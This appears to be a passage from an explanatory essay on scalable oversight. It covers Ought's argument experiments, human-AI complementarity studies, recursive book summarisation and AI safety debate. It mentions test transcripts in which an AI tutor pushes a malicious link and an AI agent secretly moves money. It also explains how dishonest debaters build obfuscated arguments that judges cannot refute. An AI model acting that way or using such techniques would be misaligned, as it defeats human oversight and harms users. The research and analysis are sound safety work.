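In another case, the judges never had the information they needed. The claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". A reader of the whole review would know that the critic was mocking immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate. But these clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could quote only 200. A judge might think the claim 60% likely after reading the quotations, while a reader of the full review would think it less than 10% likely. More careful judging would not remove that difference.

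Ought suggested letting the second expert reply with a claim of their own, backed by quotations. A claim such as "One of the activists has finished college" is short, relevant and easy for another judge to check. This seems a good remedy when one fact settles the matter, but it would help less when a reviewer conveys an opinion through tone. One critic praised a film by describing, at length and with sympathy, a bad day in the life of its main character. No single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, so it was hard to prove from short quotations that the review was positive.

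The experiment had other limits, most of which Ought listed itself. Ought's employees chose the claims, looking for ones that would suit two layers of argument, and wrote the arguments for them. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said it had influenced them.

Adding a second layer also had no clear advantage. When judges saw the main claim with quotations but no smaller claims, the best rule accepted nine of 25 true claims and two of 26 false ones. This was about as good as the result with two layers, even though the judges of the top step in the larger arguments had somewhat more text. This is the most disappointing result for factored cognition, which depends on deeper trees handling tasks that shallow ones can't.

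Ought hoped to move on to five-layer arguments and to claims about whole collections of books. But it ended its experiments on checking at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

### Subtasks chosen by a model

By 2026 a language model could divide a task into parts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues asked in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) whether people and a model could do better together than either alone. They used GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and recruited people online who had experience checking AI output but no special knowledge of the subjects.

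The model split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. If the score was below 80%, a person answered that subtask. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. On average, it produced 8.86 subtasks per question and sent 1.77 of them, or 20%, to people.

Xu and colleagues tried this only on questions where the model's confidence had been lowest. They report the results as percentages, which don't show how few questions there were, so the counts below are those percentages multiplied by the number of test questions. "People alone" means the majority answer of three people who had no help from the researchers' model.

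| Questions | Number | Right: people alone | Right: model alone | Right: with subtasks | Change from people alone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (finding and linking facts) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | +10 |
| QuALITY (understanding long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | +25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +18 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | −2 |
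| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −42 |
| Three sets on deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | −53 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | −6 |

The 18-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about the permeability of textiles. The ten-point gain on FACTS Search also comes from two questions, and the 25-point gain on QuALITY comes from four. With so few questions, a repeat using different ones could easily show losses instead of gains.

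FACTS Search is still the best case for dividing work between people and a model. Its harder questions, such as which politician joined a certain council in the same year as two other events, link several facts that can each be looked up separately. The model could identify those on which it had low confidence, and it sent almost half of the subtasks to people. Together, people and the model answered more questions correctly than either did alone.

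The gain on QuALITY has a different explanation, because people answered only 0.5% of the subtasks and can hardly have contributed to it. The model did nearly all the work, and it got ten questions right whether or not they were divided. The 25-point gain measures how much better the model was than people who had to read a whole story in about ten minutes.

Only one of the 12 GPQA questions was answered correctly, a chemistry problem whose steps had a fixed order. The others required someone to consider several technical constraints together. For some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked nobody for help and combined its mistakes into a wrong final answer. The damage may be smaller than the figure of 42 points, though, because the correct answer to every GPQA question was, by an oversight, the first option. Nobody can tell how many of the people working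 alone knew the answer and how many had noticed the pattern.

The model made a simpler mistake on the logic puzzles in BIG-Bench. It created subtasks for translating each person's statement into formal logic, which is easy, but sometimes created none for the hard part, working out which statements could be true together. It then had to do that part without help while combining the answers.

### Gardening advice with a malicious link

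For the questions about deception, people read a conversation or a record of an AI system's work and judged whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People alone judged nine of the 17 cases correctly and the model alone 14, but with subtasks the final answer was wrong every time. The introduction to the paper by Xu and colleagues gives this score of zero as a gain of zero points, which wrongly suggests that the subtasks made no difference.

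In two cases, the model produced no subtask to check whether an AI was secretly doing something wrong. In the first, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link, and the model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In the second, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and verifying payments. It answered all 14 confidently and sent none to a person.

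These transcripts had an obvious topic, and the model divided the topic when it should have divided the question. About a third of the transcripts in the three sets contained no deception, so someone who called every AI harmless would normally get some right. A score of zero suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the question at all.

A careful person at the bottom of this tree couldn't have prevented the failure, because someone asked which plants keep weeds down can answer perfectly without ever learning that there was a link. Excluding the questions about deception, the subtasks produced 36 right answers out of 105, compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the model. The method therefore did about as well as either on those questions, but it failed completely on the questions about deception, which matter most for supervising AI.

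The division might have done less damage if the model had sent people the subtasks on which they could correct it. But it sent a subtask to a person only when its confidence in its own answer was low, and its confidence was a poor guide to where people could correct it. Xu and colleagues also compared people's answers with the model's on a larger set of 952 undivided questions. On 85 of these, most people were right and the model was wrong. A system that chose between the two answers mainly by confidence used the people's answer on only nine of the 85. On the questions about deception, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

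### When people see the model's answer

Another group worked on the same difficult questions but saw each question whole, along with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. On the 46 test questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, this help raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it had got wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance.

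Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. Even when the model's own answer was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. They were then right in 22% of cases, presumably because the other suggestion was sometimes correct, while people who rejected the suggestions were right in 29%. This comparison is weak evidence, since people who reject a suggestion may know more about the question. The problem is clearer in 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and most people with help answered wrongly, although most people without help found the right answer. Eight of the 15 came from FACTS Search, where people could have looked the answer up.

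Suggestions often helped on long stories, though, because a person who had missed a detail could go back to the relevant passage and check it. Xu and colleagues think the effort of checking explains the difference. A suggestion improves people's judgement when it makes an answer easier to verify, but on a tedious question people use it as an excuse not to do the work.

They found no such pattern among people who worked on subtasks. They say this is because these people didn't see the model's answers. But elsewhere the paper says that the screen these people used showed each subtask with the model's proposed answer and a coloured mark for its confidence. These descriptions conflict, and the explanation works only if the screen hid the answers.

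Another possible explanation is that the failure on questions about deception hid some over-reliance. Over-reliance would raise accuracy on the 46 questions the model had got right, but 14 of those were about deception, and the subtasks led to a wrong answer on every one. This alone would have lowered the average, whether or not people relied on the model's answers. On the other 32 questions, accuracy with subtasks was about 52%.

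### A larger test of both kinds of help

An experiment from October 2026 supports that suspicion. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them relevant to safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. In its version of the subtask method, which was meant to fix the earlier one, the model had to state the overall aim first and explain what each subtask contributed to it. This time people certainly saw the model's answers, because they were already on the screen wherever the model was confident.

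The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of questions without help and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions that the model (Google's Gemini) got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Suppose Gemini and three people each answer 100 questions, and Gemini gets about 63 right. With subtasks, the people get roughly seven more of those 63 right, but roughly five fewer of the other 37, so their score rises by about two. An overseer who already has Gemini's answers gains nothing from the additional seven, since Gemini also got them right, and loses five answers that could have corrected Gemini's mistakes.

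The method was meant to divide work between people and a model, but people had little to do except look over the model's work and agree. In a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in more than 80% of sessions it left none for the person to answer.

Showing people several possible answers had a similar effect, even though the researchers tried to prevent it by offering three answers instead of two, putting them in random order and hiding the model's confidence. On questions that the model, Anthropic's Sonnet, got wrong, people's accuracy still fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In one set of questions about deception, when the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer was the model's top one, so its explanations may have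 made the wrong answer more convincing.

The effect also appeared in a task close to real supervision. Without help, people recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in one set, compared with 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with a list of answers.

Some of this may have causes other than over-reliance. The researchers compared groups of people but did not establish that the help caused the differences between them. They also used a different model for each kind of help, so the results don't show which kind was worse. Neither model could search the web, which may explain why accuracy on fact-finding questions fell by 26 points with the list. Both kinds of help also raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about bias and fairness. Still, accuracy where the model was wrong fell sharply with both kinds of help, which is stronger evidence of over-reliance than the earlier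 experiment could provide.

Rishub Jain and colleagues had found a more promising approach in the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People relied on the model more sensibly when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. Combining people's answers with the model's was 89.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the model and 80.6% for people. That is a modest gain on one kind of task, and Jain also led both of the 2026 projects, so the three studies aren't independent. But the effect of leaving out the verdict makes sense, because people then have to decide what the evidence shows instead of just accepting the model's answer.

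*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also suggests asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. For the questions about deception, Xu and colleagues propose a different screen, where people read the full conversation and the model highlights suspicious passages. Someone reading about weeds and cats would at least see the link. Showing the full conversation would also mean that the method no longer depends on helpers who know only their own part.

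## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

On the questions about deception, the model failed because it chose the wrong subtasks. Summarising a novel seems to avoid this problem, since a program can cut the text into consecutive passages without understanding it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues chose this task to try decomposition on realistic work. Christiano was one of the OpenAI team's two managers.

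*Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a short announcement from OpenAI, describes its book-summarising project as a test of scalable oversight because judging a summary of a book normally means reading the book. That took the project's workers over 12 hours on average.

### From 200 passages to one summary

The program cuts a typical book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 450 English words each. A language model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarises each group in at most 192 tokens, which leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book. The model merges these in groups of up to eight and then, in a fourth and final round, merges the results into one summary of at most 384 tokens, or nearly 300 words.

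A passage from the middle of a novel often makes little sense alone, so the model also received summaries of the passages just before it. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for about ten full-length summaries.

People supervised individual steps of this process. For a passage of the book, they spent about two and a half minutes reading, then either four minutes writing a summary or a minute and a half comparing two of the model's. When the task was to combine summaries of several parts, they read the model's summaries instead of the book. They looked for accurate, coherent summaries that covered what mattered and, where possible, described larger developments. The model first learned to imitate people's summaries and then to produce the kind people preferred.

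Reading and summarising a whole book takes more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks. In the time people took to produce 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

The saving depends on judging each summary only against the text the model received. If a lower summary contains a mistake, a higher one that repeats it faithfully counts as accurate. Wu and colleagues wanted to let people consult the book when the lower summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could read only a little text at once and it would have made the work harder to organise.

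### How much of iterated amplification it used

The project kept the central idea of iterated amplification, since people judged summaries of long passages with the help of a model trained on shorter ones. But a fixed rule divided the book, so neither the people nor the model had to decide what to ask. Wu and colleagues also started training at the lowest level and moved up when the summaries looked good enough, whereas training on the 2018 puzzles covered all levels at once. They did not distil the process into a single model that could summarise a book directly. Such a model would have had to read the whole book at once and would have saved little computation, because most of the work is at the lowest level.

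Leaving this out means that the book model, unlike the trained model in the puzzles, has to go through more than 200 steps for every new book. A mistake in any of them can end up in the final summary.

### Ratings by people who had read the books

Wu and colleagues tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on 40 of the most popular books published in 2020, which were too recent to have been in the training data. Two people read each book, and each wrote a summary and rated the others from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's were clearly worse.

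Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than the summaries from any single step. This would be expected if people who judge a single step can't see the mistakes inherited from lower-level summaries.

Models trained only on the opening of each book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the step that merges their summaries) did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, because supervision of small tasks carried over to much larger ones. But training on the higher levels added little, which is less encouraging. The last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't explain why. One possible cause is that people agreed less about which summary was better when they were working from less coherent summaries. If so, human judgement is least reliable near the top of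 the tree, where the method most depends on it.

On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the large models beat earlier systems by three to four points on ROUGE, a measure of how much wording two texts share. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of these books were in their model's training data.

Another test, NarrativeQA, consists of questions about books and film scripts, which a second model had to answer from the summaries alone. It scored 21.0 with the summaries one level below the top and 18.5 with only the final summary, so the last merge removed some of the answers. An earlier system that searched the original text had scored 32.0. OpenAI corrected its first claim about this test after learning that earlier work had done better.

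### How Nicolas Flamel disappears

The paper includes the model's summary of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which Harry simply realises that a teacher is after the Stone. In the novel, the children work out what is hidden at their school from the name Nicolas Flamel. Harry first reads it on the train to school, on a card that comes with a chocolate frog and describes the headmaster's past work on alchemy with Flamel. Months later the children hear the name again and search the library for it, but they don't find it until Harry comes across another copy of the card. They then learn that Flamel made the Stone.

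Suppose the first card falls within one 600-token passage. Most of the passage is about sweets and Harry getting to know Ron, so a good summary would say that the two boys share some food and become friends. Flamel is only a name in small print. The instructions for judging summaries told people to penalise unimportant details, so a summary that mentioned him would probably have lost the comparison. His name would then be lost at the first step without anyone having made a mistake.

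The second card turns up dozens of passages later. By then the model's input includes summaries of only the last ten or so passages, and the train journey isn't among them. The model can report that Harry finds the name on a card, but not that he had read it before. The later steps can't restore the connection, because they work only from summaries. Even if one summary had kept the name, the next merge might have dropped it to make room for material from up to a dozen other summaries.

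A model may be able to fill such a gap from memory if the book is famous. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in *Harry Potter*, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although Voldemort now had a different name. This makes famous books a poor test of the method.

### Errors that look like part of the plot

The same summary states that Harry's parents died in a car crash, which is a lie his aunt and uncle tell him in the novel. A summary of the opening could reasonably include the crash, since nothing in the opening shows that it never happened. The novel later reveals the truth, but this didn't replace the false version in the top-level summary.

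The model also misread a scene in *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A mistake like this can survive because it makes an event look important. People judging the next level of summaries would want to keep a marriage proposal, which matters far more to the plot than a dance.

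Even highly rated summaries contained errors. In *Dear Edward*, a boy named Edward is the only survivor of a plane crash. In the model's summary, which was rated 6, he receives a letter from a man called Mark, who has left him $7.3 million. According to the human-written summary, Mark was on the plane, and the money came to Edward through Mark's brother. Someone who had read only the model's summary would have no reason to suspect an error.

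But a reader who does become suspicious can check. Because the letter is a single event, the reader can trace it down the tree from the final summary to the passage it came from. Wu and colleagues count this as one of the main advantages of decomposition, and it is useful because checking a few claims this way takes far less time than reading the book.

### Omissions and missing connections

When a summary leaves something out, it gives the reader nothing to follow up. In *In an Instant*, a boy called Oz dies in the cold after a family friend, Bob, tricks him, and the police eventually arrest Bob. One of the model's summaries mentions the search for Oz but not Bob. A reader would have to suspect that somebody was responsible for the death before asking who. By contrast, when a summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency, readers could have noticed, because most people know he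 was president. People rarely have such knowledge about the texts they most need summarised.

Chance also affects what gets left out. Just changing where the program cut the book produced noticeably different summaries, so comparing several versions might recover some lost events. It wouldn't recover a feeling, such as resentment, that builds through many small remarks, each too minor to appear in the summary of its passage.

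A small trial suggests that a better remedy is to include the reader's question at every step. The researchers tried this with 100 questions from NarrativeQA, letting the model either answer the question or pass on whatever was relevant. By their own count, the final texts answered 29 correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. A helper who knows what the answer is for can keep a detail that would otherwise look trivial. However, someone has to think of the question first, and the whole tree has to run again for each new question.

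A summary can also contain the right events and still fail to explain the story. Raters often found that the summaries listed events with little to connect them. For example, a summary of *In an Instant* by a model trained only by imitation describes a newspaper photograph in which a bright purple glove sticks out of a survivor's sleeve, and then has someone ask whether Oz was dangerous. A reader can't tell why the glove matters or what it has to do with the question. Adding more events wouldn't help, because the connection between two distant passages isn't in either of them. The model has to add it in the steps that merge summaries, where training worked least well.

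Books that state their main points directly, as nonfiction usually does, were easier for the model to summarise. Six of the 40 test books were nonfiction, and all six were among the 11 whose model-written summaries got the highest average ratings.

### When a model can read the whole book

Many models can now take in a whole novel at once, which removes one reason for splitting it up. But a person who wants to judge the summary still needs 12 hours to read the book. People also still summarise in parts for books too long for a model to take in at once. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two ways of doing this. The model can merge summaries of the parts, as in the 2021 project, or keep a single running summary that it revises and shortens after each new passage.

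To summarise a whole book, a model can merge summaries of its parts, as in the 2021 project, or keep a single running summary that it revises and shortens after each new passage.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared merging summaries of a book's parts with summarising the book in one pass. They used 194 recent books averaging 133,000 tokens and Llama 3.1, a family of models that can take in 128,000 tokens at once. The larger model scored 42.2 with merging and 35.2 in one pass on a measure of agreement with the facts in expert summaries. The comparison gave merging an advantage because Ou and Lapata had to cut the longer books short for the one-pass version.

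The best results came from giving the model important sentences from the book along with the summaries at each merge, which raised the score to 45.6. Ou and Lapata also checked the claims about one novel by hand. About 59% were correct with plain merging, 60% when the model summarised the book in one go, and 73% with the added sentences. When the book's sentences replaced the summaries, only 49% were correct. One novel is very little evidence, but the result fits the earlier wish to let people go back to the book when the summaries weren't enough.

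Newer models gain more from having the whole text. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions about full-length novels. Supplying the whole novel could work far better than searching it for relevant passages, although most of the models still struggled with such long texts. But *SagaScale* didn't test summarising, and a model that can find Flamel when asked about him may still leave him out of a summary.

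*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a novel models include in their summaries. It collected summaries of 150 novels from nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and matched each sentence to the chapters it described. The models' summaries gave more weight to the ends of the novels than Wikipedia's plot summaries did. In 2021, people had complained that the model concentrated on the early parts. Reading the whole book at once seems to have changed which parts get neglected, without making the coverage even.

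Models' memory of books still makes the results hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The summaries from the full text were usually rated more complete, but for *Ulysses* the ones from memory mostly rated higher. The same two models compared the summaries without seeing the book, so they could have counted an invented event as extra detail.

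### Checking a summary against the book

Models might also check summaries that people have no time to check. *LongNovel* (2026) tested this by giving models a long stretch of fiction and a summary, and asking whether the summary contained errors. Half of the summaries did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 75.5% of the time on texts of 16,000 tokens and 67% on texts of 100,000. DeepSeek-v4-flash didn't get worse with length, and reached 83% on the longest texts. There were only 100 summaries at that length, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%. Stronger models have appeared since, but an error rate of about one in six is too high to rely on a single check.

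The researchers also tried cutting each summary into short segments, comparing each segment with the matching part of the book, and accepting the summary only if every segment passed. On texts of 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 83% but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 68% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers think the weaker model's mistakes added up over the many separate judgements. Ought's strictest rule for arguments about films had the same weakness, because one wrong rejection was enough to make a sound argument fail.

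Both kinds of check start from what is in the summary. *LongNovel* covers eight types of error, including wrong names, wrong causes and invented events, but not omission. A summary of *In an Instant* that never mentioned Bob could pass.

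## Arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

Someone with time to check only one passage of a novel against its summary needs to know which passage to read. In debate, an opponent who gains by finding mistakes makes that choice. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems on a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements about a question. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

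*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change that one system writes and another reviews. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to the step that calls a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

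Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification. Both divide a question until a person can handle the pieces. But in the tree of 781 copies, all 625 at the bottom answer a question, whereas a debate over the same tree follows one path down, and a person judges only one piece. The helpers in amplification cooperate, and each knows only its own piece, while both debaters know the whole dispute and one may be lying. Debate saves work because the honest debater is supposed to know, at each level, which branch contains the mistake.

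### Human debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trying this with people. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

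Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To stop debaters from evading questions, they required each side to state definite claims and object to particular ones. They added cross-examination to stop debaters from making vague statements and deciding later what they had meant. With an AI debater, developers could save a copy at the moment it makes a statement and question the copy later, without telling it how the debate continued. Since people can't be copied, a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement answered for the human debater.

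None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a wrong argument split into plausible steps, where neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the error. Barnes and Christiano believed that a debater could make one for every physics question they were studying.

Even the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is. To build the argument, they pick a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim must also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the wrong answer. The debater then argues for this claim in the same way and repeats the process. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have several useful falsehoods.

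Formal logic shows how small the error can become. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some claim A that could as easily be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. To defend A in turn, the debater picks another uncertain claim, B, and asserts two more things:

- If B, then A.
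- If "if B, then A" is true, then A is true.

Any claim F can be split into two claims, "if A, then F" and "if not A, then F". If F is true, both are true. If F is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. Splitting both claims again in the same way, using another statement B, gives four claims, of which exactly one is false if F is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

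The evidence from people is weaker than the logical argument. Barnes and Christiano published examples but no count of how often these arguments won. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, Barnes said they hadn't done so systematically. She also thought people might be naturally worse than AI models at constructing such arguments.

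### One false step in a hundred

Suppose one system argues that a new rail tunnel will stay dry in the worst flood of the century. The argument has 100 steps about water levels, seals, pumps and the power supply, and the conclusion depends on all of them. One step is false. The opponent has learned from the records of many tunnels that tunnels of this kind nearly always flood, so it knows that the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which step is false. The judge has time to check one step, and the opponent can only pick it at random, so the chance of exposing the error is 1%. Ten checks would raise this to 10%.

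More rounds of debate don't help if the opponent can't tell where the error is. If each round halves the number of steps in dispute, seven rounds narrow 100 steps to one. This always exposes the error when the opponent can tell which half contains it, but an opponent who has to guess will reach the false step about 1% of the time.

If the step the judge checks is true, the judge learns almost nothing about whether the whole argument is sound. An estimate of 50% beforehand should rise only to about 50.3%.

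Suppose instead that all 100 steps are true and the tunnel will stay dry. This time the opponent is lying when it says that such tunnels nearly always flood and that there must be an error somewhere. The judge can't distinguish this case from the previous one, because in both the argument is long, the opponent can't point to a false step, and the step the judge checks is true. Given 100 sound arguments and 100 false ones of this kind, a judge who accepts every argument that survives a check will accept all the sound ones and about 99 of the false ones. A judge who distrusts long arguments will instead reject all 200, including the sound ones.

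Requiring the judge to be very sure of each step does not solve the problem. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. Among the lowest-level claims, the largest disagreement between the debaters was over whether a claim was almost 100% or 96% likely. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

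Prime numbers give a simple example of an argument that someone can know is wrong without being able to find the error. Quick tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody has published them. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by dividing the possible values of its smaller factor into ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number.

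Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater can explain that if the proof that the test works had a mistake, a mathematician would probably find it, but nobody would expect to find the factor. So the fact that nobody has found a mistake supports the test but is weak evidence about the ranges. The physics debaters had no comparable way to convince the judge. A commenter suggested holding a debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert might only be able to say that they had solved many problems and felt this approach would get messy.

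### When every part passes inspection

Iterated amplification can fail in the same way even when no one is lying. According to Barnes, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

For example, Hugh might ask whether a very large number is prime by giving each of 100 copies a range to search for the smaller factor. If the ranges are far too large to search, each copy may report that it found nothing and that its range is probably empty. If the number is composite, 99 of the copies are right, but Hugh wrongly concludes that it is prime. A model trained on questions like these could learn to call every range empty. It would be right 99% of the time and pass nearly every spot check, but every conclusion Hugh drew from its answers would be wrong.

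In the 2018 puzzles, retraining removed errors from the answers to small questions because H could look up the facts, but here H has nothing to look up. Barnes said people can't always tell a tree with a hidden flaw from a good one without unpacking the whole tree, which is the work training was supposed to avoid. Ought's film review test didn't face this difficulty because the arguments had about four steps and judges checked all of them.

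When a conclusion depends on every step, the accuracy of the individual steps is therefore a poor guide to whether the conclusion is right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw in it. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If the conclusion that the tunnel will stay dry could be wrong only when at least 20 of the 100 steps were false, ten random checks would expose a wrong conclusion about 90% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this short or robust.

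### Writing the whole argument down

Debaters could instead write out their complete arguments in advance. A commenter on the 2020 report proposed this, and Barnes said it would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a version with a proof that the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more.

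In the software example, the writer would have to explain every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism before the reviewer made it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be fairly short but become far too long when broken into steps simple enough for a person to judge. Debate was attractive because it seemed to avoid writing all this out. In theory, a judge who reads only a short exchange between perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that weak HCH also reached. But that result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, in which case they would simply factor RSA-2048.

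### Making the other side assign probabilities

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short exchange but no longer asks the opponent to find the error. A prover, Alice, says whether a claim is true, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that it is. They then repeat the following round:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
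2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The judge's system draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she predicted its direction, and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

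At the bottom, a person's judgement replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

In the tunnel case, Bob can say that exactly one of the 100 steps is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with his view that the tunnel will flood, so Alice can't show that he is inconsistent. She has to pick a step and say that the 99% probability he gives it is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so Bob doesn't have to find the false step.

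For a debate with d rounds of division, the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues compares Alice's average reward when she is honest with what she can get otherwise. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and her divisions are stable, honesty earns her at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does, where ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors in its parts. For any strategy she might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average reward to

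(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The margin η can be made as small as we like, but halving it takes Bob about four times as much computation. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, an honest Alice gets at least 1/16 on average, while an Alice who is right half the time gets at most about 1/32. Training should therefore favour honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the conditions hold on nearly all questions and training reaches a point where neither side can do much better, Alice will answer almost every question correctly. This requires Bob to adapt to each change in Alice's strategy before she changes it again.

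### What stability excludes

A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even when the errors tend to occur together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. If there are 90 studies, 60 are favourable, and at least 15 of those would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. Fifteen is a quarter of 60, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%.

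If a conclusion needs all 90 of its steps, ρ is 90, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong 90% of the time. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't avoid this problem. Each division then has a ρ of only 2, but reaching single steps takes seven rounds. The guaranteed reward for honesty falls to 1/2⁸, or 1/256, so the protocol offers little more than checking steps at random.

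The protocol can therefore reject sound arguments. Even if the tunnel will stay dry, Bob can claim that one unknown step is false and assign 99% to each. An honest Alice gains 0.01 by challenging a step, while an Alice with a flawed argument gains zero. That difference is so small that it provides almost no training signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the limit on a dishonest Alice holds whether or not her argument is stable. They suggest that debaters could have a computer check mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

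The protocol also requires Bob to know whatever Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model and has hidden the error herself, she can pick the false step and say that Bob's 99% is too high. The theorem shows only that a good Bob exists. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Bob's computation also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 91-digit number for the 100 steps of the tunnel argument, so in practice Alice would have to divide that argument over several rounds.

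The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

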